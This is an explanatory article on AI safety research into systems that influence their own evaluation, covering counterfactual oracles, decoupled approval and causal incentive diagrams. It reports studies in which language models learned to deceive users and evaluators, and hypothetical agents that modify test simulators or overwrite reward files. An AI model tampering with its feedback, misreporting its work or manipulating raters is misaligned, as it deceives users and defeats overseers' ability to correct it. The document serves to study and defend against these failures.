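# Feedback designs that keep an AI system from influencing its own evaluation

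## How an AI system can influence the feedback that corrects it

Developers correct AI systems largely by having an evaluator (a person, a group or another model) rate what they do, then training them to earn higher ratings. This works as long as the ratings reflect how well a system behaved. But a capable system may be able to affect what the evaluator sees and thinks, or the file that stores the rating. It can then raise its rating either by doing what people want or by influencing how they rate it. Several proposals in AI safety research try to judge each action with feedback that the action cannot affect, so that the system can raise its rating only by doing what people want.

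Developers usually train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, people compare outputs and say which they prefer. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those comparisons so that it can score new outputs. They then train the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs while keeping it close to a reference model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that RLHF tends to conflate: what developers really want (such as a correct program), what a human rater with limited time approves, and what the reward model scores, which is the only one that training acts on directly.

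### Why a fixed proxy fails

The reward model's score is a proxy for something that people care about but cannot easily measure. According to Goodhart's law, once people or machines start optimizing for a measure, it stops tracking what it was meant to track. The harder they optimize for it, the more it diverges from the real goal.

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a version of the law as a theorem. Its example is a recommender system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. These four compete because users have finite attention, and in the model the sum of their squares is at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximize only revenue and engagement quality.

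If none of the four quantities can fall below zero, the best possible outcome gives each a value of 5, for a total of 20. The system instead moves toward an outcome where revenue and engagement quality are each about 7.1 and the other two are zero, for a total of about 14. When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran the example, the total rose at first, leveled off and then dropped quickly, ending below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two quantities the designer picks.

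As long as any quantity the proxy omits is above its minimum, the system can reduce it slightly to increase something the proxy includes. It continues until every omitted quantity reaches its minimum. The theorem shows that people's well-being then falls below any chosen level, provided that the minimum is low enough and that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.

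*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a lower bound on how much information about people's preferences a fixed, outcome-based objective must contain before a very capable system could safely maximize it. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes a designer would have to list. The designer would have to list many because most will turn out to be unattainable. For a coding agent, the paper puts the bound at perhaps terabytes multiplied by millions or billions. The proof assumes that one outcome's value can't be used to infer another's, except within clusters of outcomes that all have the same value. Marklund and colleagues argue that more realistic generalization would not solve the designer's problem, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work.

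### The correction reply and its weak point

Both results concern fixed objectives, but an objective can be changed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore study a second version of their model, in which a human checks the state of the world at regular intervals and either gives the system a new proxy or switches it off. At each review, she builds the proxy from the quantities that matter most to her at the margin, relative to the resources they require. Close to the current state of the world, any gain in that proxy is also a real gain. Repeating this over short steps guarantees improvement, provided that the system doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than she can react. Marklund and colleagues also name continual learning of human preferences as a possible remedy.

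This is a good reply, and developers do often revise objectives, but it depends on the model's assumptions. In the model, the human sees the true state of the world, her preferences don't change, and the new proxy she sends arrives intact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say their solution also requires that the system not hinder her ability to adjust the proxy, but they don't prove that it won't.

A hypothetical case from Marklund and colleagues shows how an AI system can influence the feedback meant to correct it. A coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid, and its score depends on the number of outages and on whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages come from protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them. To keep passing the tests, it modifies the simulator. Engineers who relied on the tests to catch problems would find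 nothing wrong until a blackout occurred.

### Four targets of influence

The feedback channel is everything between an action and the training signal. Tampering means changing that channel so that the recorded feedback no longer reflects the evaluator's undisturbed judgement. A system can do this at four places, and a defence at one may not protect the others.

An AI system can alter the recorded feedback directly, so that it no longer reflects the evaluator's opinion, much as a courier might enter his own five-star rating when a customer signs on his phone. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer, works out how to write its own update, and installs a reward function that always returns the maximum reward. Some versions of Super Mario have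 a real bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, which a capable agent could use to set its score directly.

An AI system can influence its feedback by changing what the evaluator sees. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns a reward whenever it detects no trash. The robot can get the reward by breaking its own camera. An owner who checked the room only through that camera would also see no trash and be satisfied.

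An AI system can influence its feedback by changing what the evaluator believes, even when the evaluator sees all the evidence. Similarly, a mechanic can show a customer her worn brake pads and still persuade her that they will last another year. A better view of the pads would not help the customer, because she has already seen them and drawn the wrong conclusion.

An AI system can influence its feedback by changing what the evaluator wants. *Discovering Agents* (2022) discusses a common worry about recommender systems: people with more extreme views are easier to predict, so a system scored on clicks may do better by nudging users towards such views than by serving the views they already hold. This is the hardest of the four kinds of influence to detect, because the users end up seeing the content plainly, holding no false beliefs about it and rating it sincerely. Calling this tampering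 means treating their earlier preferences as the standard, but people also change their minds for good reasons.

### Reading incentives off a diagram

Whether a system gains anything by reaching one of these targets depends on what affects its score. A causal influence diagram shows this as a graph, with a node for each decision, chance event and score, and an arrow wherever one can directly affect another.

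A small causal diagram of this feedback has three nodes: the system's action, a person's state (what she believes and wants), and her rating, which is the system's score. One arrow runs directly from the action to the rating, because she is rating what the system did. Another runs from the action to her state, because advice and content change what people believe and want. A third runs from her state to the rating, because what she believes and wants affects how she rates the action.

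A system has a control incentive over a variable when influencing that variable is a means to a higher score. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) defines this precisely with a thought experiment. Suppose the system could choose how its action affects the variable separately from the action's other effects. The incentive exists if that choice would change the expected score under every policy that is optimal for the system.

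They then prove a criterion for diagrams with a single decision. A control incentive over a variable is possible only if a path of arrows leads from the action, through that variable, to the score. This direction holds because, without such a path, either the action cannot change the variable or the variable cannot change the score, so the score in the thought experiment stays the same. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) makes the same point in terms of ability and motive, both of which a system needs. In the three-node graph, the person's state lies on a path from action to rating, so an incentive to change her is possible. Deleting the arrow into her state would remove the system's ability to change it, and deleting the arrow out of her state would remove the motive.

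As Everitt and colleagues note in their work on reward tampering, applying the criterion to a diagram can rule out an incentive but cannot show that one is present, because an arrow means only that one thing can depend on another. The diagram also does not measure how strong an incentive is, and drawing it requires knowing the causal structure. *Discovering Agents* adds the condition that the rules linking the variables must not respond to other rules in the diagram, including the system's policy. A model of a user's tastes might break this condition if developers kept refitting it to clicks from people whom the system had already influenced.

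Even when a correct diagram has no path that gives a system an incentive to influence something, the system may still influence it as a side effect, which is an influence that the objective does not reward as a means. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of exercise, which makes people fitter and also dirties their gym clothes. Dirtying the clothes some other way would not make anyone fitter, so a system that aims at fitness has no reason to control them, but they still get dirty. Similarly, a recommender whose score ignored its users' opinions would have no incentive to shift those opinions, but its posts might still shift them every day. Removing the incentive means that training no longer searches for ways to change people, but the diagram does not show whether the changes that still occur are tolerable.

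### Evidence from language models

In two studies from 2024, language models learned to influence their evaluators. In one of them, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small chat model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool failed, which the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error, and it learned to say that the booking had gone through. In another setting, users asked whether they should try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a pleasant experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks so that more of them went ahead. Williams and colleagues concede that the second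 setting is unrealistic, but it matches the three-node graph, in which the action changes the person and the changed person gives a better rating.

"On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback" describes a therapy-like setting where only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to identify those users from cues in the conversation and behaved properly with everyone else. Filtering bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings. In another setting, where the model had learned to lie to users about bookings, filtering stopped the lies, but the model began talking users out of booking.

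Wen and colleagues used RLHF to train one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. They hired 45 people to judge the results, with three minutes for an answer and ten for a program. Training raised approval by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed how often the models were right. When the question-answering model was trained with a reward model built for that task, the share of its wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. For incorrect programs, the share rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The question-answering model had become better at making up convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few simple tests people tend to try. Models that the team trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed training signal was the cause.

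*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) tested a much stronger model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in conversations about public policy, finance and health with participants in Britain, the United States and India. The whole study included 10,101 people. The model had a covert goal, such as winning the participant over to a policy. When it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, 30.3% of its responses in the policy conversations contained at least one, most often an appeal to fear or guilt or an attack on some other group. When it was given only the goal and an instruction not to deceive, the figure was 8.8%. Participants in the policy and finance conversations changed their beliefs more often than people who read static cards arguing one side, while the results for health were mixed. More manipulation did not reliably lead to more persuasion.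 Because the model got its goal from a prompt, the experiment is evidence about ability, whereas the 2024 studies are evidence about motive, since their models were rewarded with better ratings for misleading people without being told to do so.

An AI system's actions can influence its evaluator, and therefore the score the evaluator gives. Designers who want to prevent this can change when the evaluator gives feedback, whose judgement counts, and what evidence the evaluator has. Feedback can come before anyone knows how an action turned out, or long afterwards. The judgement could be that of the person as she is now, or as she would have been without the system. The evidence might be a simulation of what happens when someone follows the system's advice, or events in a world where nobody read the system's answer.

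## The counterfactual oracle, rewarded only for answers nobody reads

An answer cannot influence its own score if nobody reads it before it is scored. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) based a design for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, on this observation.

Even an oracle that only answers questions may be unsafe, because people can act on an answer in ways that change the thing it is about. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would earn full reward for this self-fulfilling prediction, so it has a control incentive over the company. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes a broader worry that such an oracle could gain by making the whole world more predictable, and that the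 most predictable worlds may be ones with no people left alive.

### A reward that depends on erasure

Armstrong and O'Rourke make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible outputs would get people to release it from confinement, and release brings the highest possible reward. An ordinary oracle would choose such an output. The operators could end every episode before anyone saw the answer, but then the oracle would have no reason to give a useful one.

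Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding a small random share of the oracle's answers and scoring only those. A user asks for some measurable quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle outputs a number. Usually the oracle gets a reward of zero, and the operators shut it down before anyone reads the answer. Occasionally, a random event they call an erasure hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system keeps a copy, waits until the true value of F is available from a source the designers chose in advance, and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

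In symbols, the reward is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here E is the erasure event, and I_E is 1 if an erasure happens and 0 otherwise. S is a proper scoring rule, a formula whose expected value is highest when o equals E(F), the expected value of F. One such rule is the negative squared error, −(F − o)². If o has no effect on F, the expected score is −Var(F) − (E(F) − o)², where Var(F) is the variance of F. The oracle can change only the second term, which reaches its maximum of zero at o = E(F).

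Answers that people read add nothing to the expected reward, which is therefore the probability of an erasure multiplied by the expected score given an erasure. The probability is constant, and the expected score is highest when o = E(F | E), the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. This calculation requires that o have no effect on F, which is true because nobody reads the answer. Rarer erasures lower the expected reward but don't change the best answer.

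Everitt and colleagues describe the design as a coin flip between two modes. In read mode, the answer can affect the world, but the reward is always zero, so the oracle has no motive to use that influence. In reward mode, the answer is scored but nobody reads it, so the oracle has no reader to influence for a higher score. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the same design with two copies of the world, one where people read the answer and one where nobody does. Only the unread copy has an arrow to the score, and the answer has no arrow into that copy.

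### The company experiment

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees the prediction, the first company earns 25, the next 24, and so on down to zero. If people do see it, investors and consumers react, and the company earns 70% of the profit it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the profit the oracle predicted.

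If the oracle publicly predicts 6 for the company that would earn 6 unaided, the company earns 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. The prediction matches what the company would have earned without a prediction, but is 1.8 below what it actually earns.

Suppose developers instead scored the oracle on answers people had read, and kept correcting it towards the profit they observed. Its next prediction would be 7.8, and the company would earn 8.88. Predicting 8.88 would produce about 9.53. The sequence approaches 10.5, where the prediction equals the profit it produces, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The squared error there is zero, so developers could not tell from the score that the figure is 75% above what the company would have earned without a prediction.

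A different scoring rule can make this much worse. Armstrong and O'Rourke's family of proper scoring rules includes 2Fo − o², which differs from the negative squared error only by F². When nobody reads the answer, the oracle can't affect F², so the two rules have the same best answer. When people do read it, F becomes 4.2 + 0.6o for this company, and the score becomes 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps rising with the prediction. The oracle would therefore do best to predict the highest profit it could, however inaccurate.

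In the experiment, the counterfactual oracle's error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on predictions that people read, because the network was learning what profits would be if nobody saw a prediction. This confirms the algebra in a very simple setting. The network only had to learn 26 fixed numbers, so the result is weak evidence about a system that can look for other ways to raise its score.

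### Answers about a world without the answer

Whether the gap between 6 and 7.8 matters depends on why someone is asking. Suppose a city asks how many people will drown in next month's flood. If nobody hears the answer, 200 people will drown, but if the city hears "200", it will evacuate and almost nobody will drown. An oracle scored on answers that people read would be scored down for saying 200, although that is what the city needs to know. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) makes the general point that people asking about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A counterfactual oracle can give them because its score never depends on what people do after a warning.

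There is a nasty catch, which is that an erasure would withhold a real flood warning. Holtman's own version of the oracle avoids this by moving the erasures into the system's planning. The oracle learns a model of the real world from ordinary observations, then makes a modified copy in which people always see a blank screen. It works out which answer would best predict events in the copy, and displays that answer in the real world. (Holtman uses the same method to protect reward functions that people revise.)

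Without random erasures, the oracle has no records of how people behave after seeing a blank screen, which is what it has to predict. Holtman suggests that a more sophisticated learner could use earlier occasions when people asked about something else and got an answer that told them nothing about the present question. That seems reasonable for a routine question but less so for an unusual one, where the oracle may have few comparable occasions to learn from.

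Heitzig (2026) writes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* that a counterfactual prediction "describes the wrong world" for someone who wants to know what will happen now that she has read the answer. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. Announcing either 10% or 90% would make that figure true, and so would announcing 80%, though precariously. An oracle that reports any one of these figures therefore determines the startup's chance of success.

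Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of values, using a rule that leaves it nothing to choose. The rule picks the smallest set that meets two conditions. However people narrow the answer down before acting on it, the resulting probability must be in the set, and every value in the set must be one that could result from such narrowing. Under a mild assumption, a simplified version of the answer runs from the value with no information to the value that repeated asking would settle on, or from 6 to 10.5 for the company above. This range shows how much the answer itself matters, but it is much less precise than a single value. Set-valued forecasts are also hard to reward with a proper scoring rule, so Heitzig's answer can't simply replace o in the reward formula.

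Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, gets a similar comparison from a predictor with no reward function. The predictor receives a signal whenever an erasure happens, and it normally predicts as though that signal had just appeared. Operators can also ask for a prediction without the signal, and the difference between the two predictions shows how manipulative an answer could be. In the company example, they would compare 6 with 10.5. The second figure is the kind of self-confirming prediction that the design exists to avoid, so operators have to handle it carefully.

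### What the operators have to arrange

The automatic system needs something to check the answer against, even though nobody has read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The oracle has an incentive to answer well only if doctors still test that treatment after an erasure. Questions about the distant future are impractical. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that checking a plan for a healthy climate in 100 years would mean waiting 100 years to give the reward. Much of what people want from AI systems also has no true value that a machine could look up. Decoupled approval is a related method for cases where an evaluator has to judge, and it collects a rating for one action while the system takes another.

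Training also uses only a fraction of the answers. If the system erases one answer in a hundred, 10,000 questions yield 100 scored answers, and 100 users get no answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke get more scored answers from each erasure by letting several questions share it, with a reward equal to the sum of the scores. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that the arrangement is otherwise close to ordinary machine learning. An erasure selects the current episode as a training example, and the oracle keeps learning while people use it. Christiano, in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, describes the same scheme and expects it to be fairly cheap, since developers already label small samples of data.

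A user whose answer is erased will want to ask again, and this breaks the construction. Suppose the user then consults a second oracle, and let E₁ and E₂ be the erasures of the first and second oracles' answers. The user wants E(F | E₁, E₂), the expected value when nobody reads either answer. But the first oracle's best answer is E(F | E₁), which includes the effect of the second oracle's prediction. In the company example, if the second oracle publishes 6 whenever the first one's answer is erased, the first will learn to predict 7.8. If the second then trains on episodes in which the first publishes 7.8, it will learn to predict 8.88, and their predictions will climb towards the self-confirming 10.5 even though each oracle learns only from its own unread answers.

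This could happen without anyone meaning to ask twice. A commenter on Dai's post imagines several groups that each build their own counterfactual oracle for the same market. Unless they coordinate their erasures, each oracle trains on a world that the others are influencing. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which applies a similar idea to models that predict text, proposes having the model predict only from worlds that contain no powerful AI systems. That condition is hard to meet now that so many people consult AI models. Holtman's planning model does not remove the problem either, because the people in it may also turn to a second oracle when they see a blank screen.

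### If the oracle can tell, or can cheat

The argument so far assumes that the oracle doesn't know whether people will read a given answer. If it knew that they would, it would expect zero reward regardless of its answer. It would then have no incentive to manipulate them or to be accurate, and its behaviour would depend on whatever habits it had learned in training.

Christiano's formal guarantee requires that the learner can't predict the random draw, which happens after the learner decides. Scored and unscored cases then look the same to the system, so if it behaves well when scored, it must also behave well when unscored. *Conditioning Predictive Models* considers a case where this is harder to secure. Developers ask a model to predict a world in which people have committed to ignoring its output if a random draw comes up a certain way. This works only if the model treats the draw as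 truly random, and developers can't guarantee that through the observations they give it. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, cite evidence that AI systems can now detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. But systems usually detect a test from details that real use lacks, and there are no such details if the operators make the draw after the answer is final.

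A harder objection is that the system could hack its scorer. Dai originally argued that cheating was impossible, because the true value doesn't depend on the answer and a simple distance formula compares the two. In the comments, Alex Turner replied that the scorer is a physical machine, and that making it very hard to hack raises the same problems as confining a capable system in a box. Paul Christiano answered that gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network to reduce its error, won't optimize for hacking the scorer. He thought the worry belonged under inner alignment, the problem of whether training produces a system that pursues the goal it was trained on.

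Dai came to accept much of Turner's point. One possible system minimizes the true distance between its answer and the right value, and another minimizes whatever number the scorer records. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so developers can't tell from those episodes which one they have. Even the first system could reduce the distance by changing the right value if it escaped its box. To prevent this, training would have to produce a system that acts as if it had no influence over the right value even when it has some, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

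The scorer also has to stay secure until the true value arrives. Dai suggests that an oracle might predict that a hostile agent will control its reward by then. The oracle's best answer would then be whatever that agent would reward.

The zero reward for read answers removes the motive to manipulate only if the oracle is indifferent to later questions. An oracle that had learned to maximize its reward over many questions could use a read answer to make later ones easier. Christiano said that most algorithms in common use optimize reward within one episode, and Dai argued that gradient descent would push against longer-term goals. Evan Hubinger was less reassured, because systems with longer-term goals might be simpler and so easier for training to find. Armstrong and O'Rourke's proof doesn't settle the question, because they assume that the oracle maximizes only R.

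### Short answers and fixed datasets

Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but limits what the oracle can output. It must choose from a short list that the designers believe to be safe, perhaps just "yes" and "no", so it can't write a message that talks people into releasing it. Because people can judge the results themselves, the oracle can answer a wider range of questions. To find out which research project to fund, for example, they could fund the oracle's choice along with a random one and reward the oracle for the difference in results. But the oracle can still make self-fulfilling predictions, so the design suits questions whose best answer stays the same when people hear it. The lists also have to stay short. If any message up to 5 bits is safe, two oracles could together pick one of 1,024 answers by supplying 5 bits each,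 but the two halves could combine into a dangerous message if the operators can't check the first before reading the second.

Bengio and colleagues restrict the training data instead of using erasures. Their proposed predictor trains on a fixed dataset, and what happens after people use its answers may not affect any reward or the choice between saved versions of the model. It can still forecast the effects of announcing an answer. When several answers would be self-fulfilling, separate code chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. The design doesn't require withholding answers from users, but the paper gives only requirements for processing the data, not a finished algorithm. It also allows observed consequences into the dataset for a later training run, so a new predictor may learn from data that its predecessor's answers influenced.

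## Decoupled approval, which rates one action while another is taken

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, a personal assistant needs someone to judge its work, for example whether it was right to cancel a meeting or reword an email. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2020) proposes a way to learn from such judgements even when the assistant can interfere with them. At each step, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy, carries out one, and asks the evaluator to rate the other. Training uses the rating only to make the rated action more or less likely.

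Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, explains the method in his Alignment Newsletter using the example of an assistant that sometimes asks its user how satisfied she is and writes her answer to a file that its developers use for training. An ordinary reinforcement learner would gain by overwriting the file with top marks. The user can't review and approve every action in advance, and the assistant has to try things in order to learn. With decoupled approval, the assistant may still overwrite the file while exploring, but the inflated mark goes to whichever action it was asking about, which is no more likely than usual to be overwriting the file.

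### Approval-directed agents and decoupled feedback

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction* defines such an agent as one that picks the action its human operator would consider good on reflection. Approval here is a rating that already accounts for an action's expected long-term consequences. For example, an evaluator who approves of backing up a database before an upgrade has already considered what could go wrong. The agent can therefore use myopic optimization, which trains each action only on its own immediate score.

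*Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (Steven Byrnes, 2026) explains the appeal, building on an analysis by Abram Demski. An agent that maximizes a person's eventual evaluation can gain by brainwashing her. If she instead evaluates the plan as she is now, she will give brainwashing a low score because she doesn't want it. This works only if she rates the plan before it takes effect. Reinforcement learning usually collects ratings after the action, which may already have changed her or the record of what she said.

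*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reward. The robot learns about the shower's reward only while it is in the shower, so it never gets evidence that the reading is false. The paper calls such a state self-aggrandizing.

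Better reasoning about the readings can't solve this by itself. For any true reward function and any pattern of corruption, replacing every true reward r with 1 − r and changing the corruption to match produces the same readings. A robot can't tell the two worlds apart, and any change in behavior that increases its true reward in one decreases it by the same amount in the other. Everitt and colleagues use this to prove that, without some assumption about the corruption, every policy's worst-case shortfall is at least half that of the worst possible policy.

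Everitt and colleagues' remedy, decoupled reinforcement learning, is to let the robot learn about a state while it is somewhere else, for example by asking a person in the kitchen whether showering is a good idea. If at most q states give corrupt readings and the robot can learn about the shower from more than 2q states, the correct readings outnumber the corrupt ones, and a majority vote gives the true reward. A single state that developers know to be safe, such as the lab, is also enough.

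Uesato and colleagues combine the two ideas. As with Christiano's agents, the evaluator considers the agent's current situation, so no ratings are wasted on situations the agent never meets. They decouple the feedback by drawing the action the agent takes separately from the action the evaluator is asked to rate.

### Corrupt feedback decision processes

Researchers usually model reinforcement learning as a Markov decision process, with states, actions, a rule for how actions change the state, and a reward function. This model assumes that the agent always receives the true reward. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops this assumption and defines a corrupt feedback decision process, which adds queries, feedback and a corruption function c.

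At each step, the agent is in a state s, takes an action a and submits a query k. The true feedback is δ(s, k), where δ is a function chosen by the agent's designer. The action moves the world to a new state s′, and the agent receives the feedback c(s′, k, δ(s, k)). The state includes everything relevant, such as the evaluator's mood and the file that stores her ratings, so an action can distort the feedback by changing the state. The true reward function is used only to judge how well the agent did.

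In decoupled approval, the query is itself an action, and δ(s, k) is higher the more the evaluator wants the agent to take k in state s. No method can learn from feedback that c distorts in arbitrary ways, as the 2017 theorem shows. Uesato and colleagues therefore assume that corruption adds the same amount to the rating of every query:

c(s′, k, d) = d + b(s′)

Here d is the true rating and b(s′) is an offset that depends only on the new state. For example, the agent might be able to press a button that adds ten points to its next rating. The action the agent took can affect the offset, because it led to s′, but the action the agent asked about can't.

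Suppose an agent can either work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the next rating. It currently does each half the time. With decoupled approval, four combinations are equally likely:

| Action carried out | Action asked about | Recorded rating |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 |
| Work | Tamper | 0 |
| Tamper | Work | 11 |
| Tamper | Tamper | 10 |

Ordinary training always rates the action that the agent carried out, so work is rated 1, tampering is rated 10, and training reinforces tampering. Under decoupled training, the average rating is 6 for work (halfway between 1 and 11) and 5 for tampering (halfway between 0 and 10). Both averages are 5 too high, but work is still correctly rated 1 higher than tampering.

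### The policy-gradient algorithm

A policy-gradient method adjusts the parameters θ of a policy π, which gives the probability of each action in each state. The decoupled version works as follows:

1. Set the parameters θ to zero.
2. Observe the current state s.
3. Draw an action a from the policy and carry it out. Draw a query k from the same policy, independently of a.
4. Receive the new state s′ and the recorded rating d = δ(s, k) + b(s′).
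5. Update the parameters by θ ← θ + α · d · ∇ log π(k | s), and return to step 2.

The term ∇ log π(k | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make k more likely, and α sets the step size. A high rating therefore makes k more likely. The action a does not appear in the update. If k always equaled a, this would be an ordinary policy-gradient method with approval as its reward.

The proof that the offset cancels is short. The average update is proportional to

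E[d · ∇ log π(k | s)] = E[δ(s, k) · ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[b(s′) · ∇ log π(k | s)]

The offset b(s′) depends on a, and the agent draws a and k independently, so the last term equals E[b(s′)] · E[∇ log π(k | s)]. The second factor is the sum over all actions of π(k | s) · ∇ log π(k | s), which equals the sum of ∇π(k | s). That sum is zero because probabilities always add up to 1. Only the term with the true rating remains, so the average update is the same as if nobody had tampered. Because the update leaves out the effect of the agent's action on the rating, the method can also be read as a relative of path-specific objectives, which ignore gains made by changing people.

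The offset cancels only on average. In one step out of four in the example, the agent tampers while asking about tampering, gets a rating of 10 and becomes more likely to tamper. Steps in which work gets an 11 are equally common and slightly outweigh these. Large offsets therefore make training noisier, so the agent needs more ratings to learn the same thing. Uesato and colleagues also can't guarantee that a neural network trained this way will reach the best policy, but the same is true of policy gradients with clean feedback.

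### Why Q-learning needs a correction

Uesato and colleagues also adapted Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, k) of each action's rating and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. After each rating, it moves the estimate part of the way towards it:

Q(s, k) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, k) + α · d

Drawing the action and the query separately is not enough here. In runs of the example above, the estimate for tampering stayed above the estimate for work almost all the time.

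The cause is confounding by the policy, which changes during training. The action and the query are drawn from it independently at any given moment, but when the policy makes tampering likely, the agent often tampers and often asks for ratings of tampering. Most updates to the estimate for tampering therefore happen while ratings are inflated.

Suppose the agent chooses its current favourite nine times in ten. While tampering is the favourite, the average offset is 9, so tampering gets about 9 and work gets about 10. The agent rarely asks about work, so the estimate for work rises slowly, but it eventually passes the estimate for tampering. Once work is the favourite, the average offset falls to 1 and work gets only about 2. The agent now asks mostly about work, so the estimate for work drops quickly. The estimate for tampering stays near 9 because the agent now rarely asks about it, so tampering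 becomes the favourite again.

Uesato and colleagues fix this with an importance-sampling correction, which divides the step size by the probability of asking about k. If the agent asks about work one time in ten, each answer counts ten times as much. Both estimates then move at the same average rate, and the offset shifts them equally. They prove that, with this correction, the difference between any two estimates converges to the difference in true approval. The policy-gradient version needs no separate correction because ∇ log π equals ∇π / π, which already divides by the probability.

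The example was run 100 times with random starting estimates. The corrected algorithm favoured work on more than 80% of steps in 98 of the runs. Without the correction, this happened in 15 runs, and without decoupling it never happened.

### The Unlock Door experiment

To test the method on neural networks, Uesato and colleagues used REALab, a simulated 3D world with no protected channel for feedback. The feedback program has to store each value as the distance between two blocks, and the agent reads the value from that distance. The agent can push or carry the blocks like any other object, which changes the value it reads. Moving one block distorts only the next reading, while moving the other distorts every later reading.

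In the Unlock Door task, the agent walks around a large room collecting small apples worth 1 point each. Standing on a sensor unlocks a door to a large apple worth 10 points. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the best plan is to collect the small ones first.

Uesato and colleagues averaged their results over 2 training runs with different random seeds and measured each trained agent over 5,000 episodes. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. The return is the average number of points the agent really earned.

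| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval without decoupling, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
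| Secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with secure rewards received its true score directly and had nothing to gain from moving the blocks. Its 6% tampering rate therefore roughly measures how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The decoupled policy-gradient agent matched that rate. The decoupled Q-learning agent tampered somewhat more, perhaps because the correction works less well with a neural network than with a table of estimates. The experiment used only two seeds, but tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between them for every agent except those using standard reinforcement learning, whose rates differed by 20 points.

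Myopic approval alone produced most of the improvement. For the policy-gradient agents, it cut tampering from 78% to 18% and raised the return from 1.0 to 13.4. Decoupling then cut tampering to 6% but barely changed the return. A myopic agent has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, because it gets no credit for ratings it might inflate later. But when collecting apples brought it next to a block, it moved the block to raise its next rating. Some of the improvement may also come from the approval signal, which gave the agent feedback at every step on how good its action was for the task.

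How much decoupling helps depends on whether the agent encounters chances to tamper on its way to the goal. In a second task, Seek-Avoid, Uesato and colleagues used a learned approval signal that gave tampering low ratings. The approval agents without decoupling tampered in only 1% of episodes, so decoupling had little to improve. Decoupling made a much larger difference in 1,000 small, randomly generated decision processes with large offsets. The decoupled policy-gradient agent earned more than 80% of its approver's return in all of them, while the version without decoupling did so in 35%.

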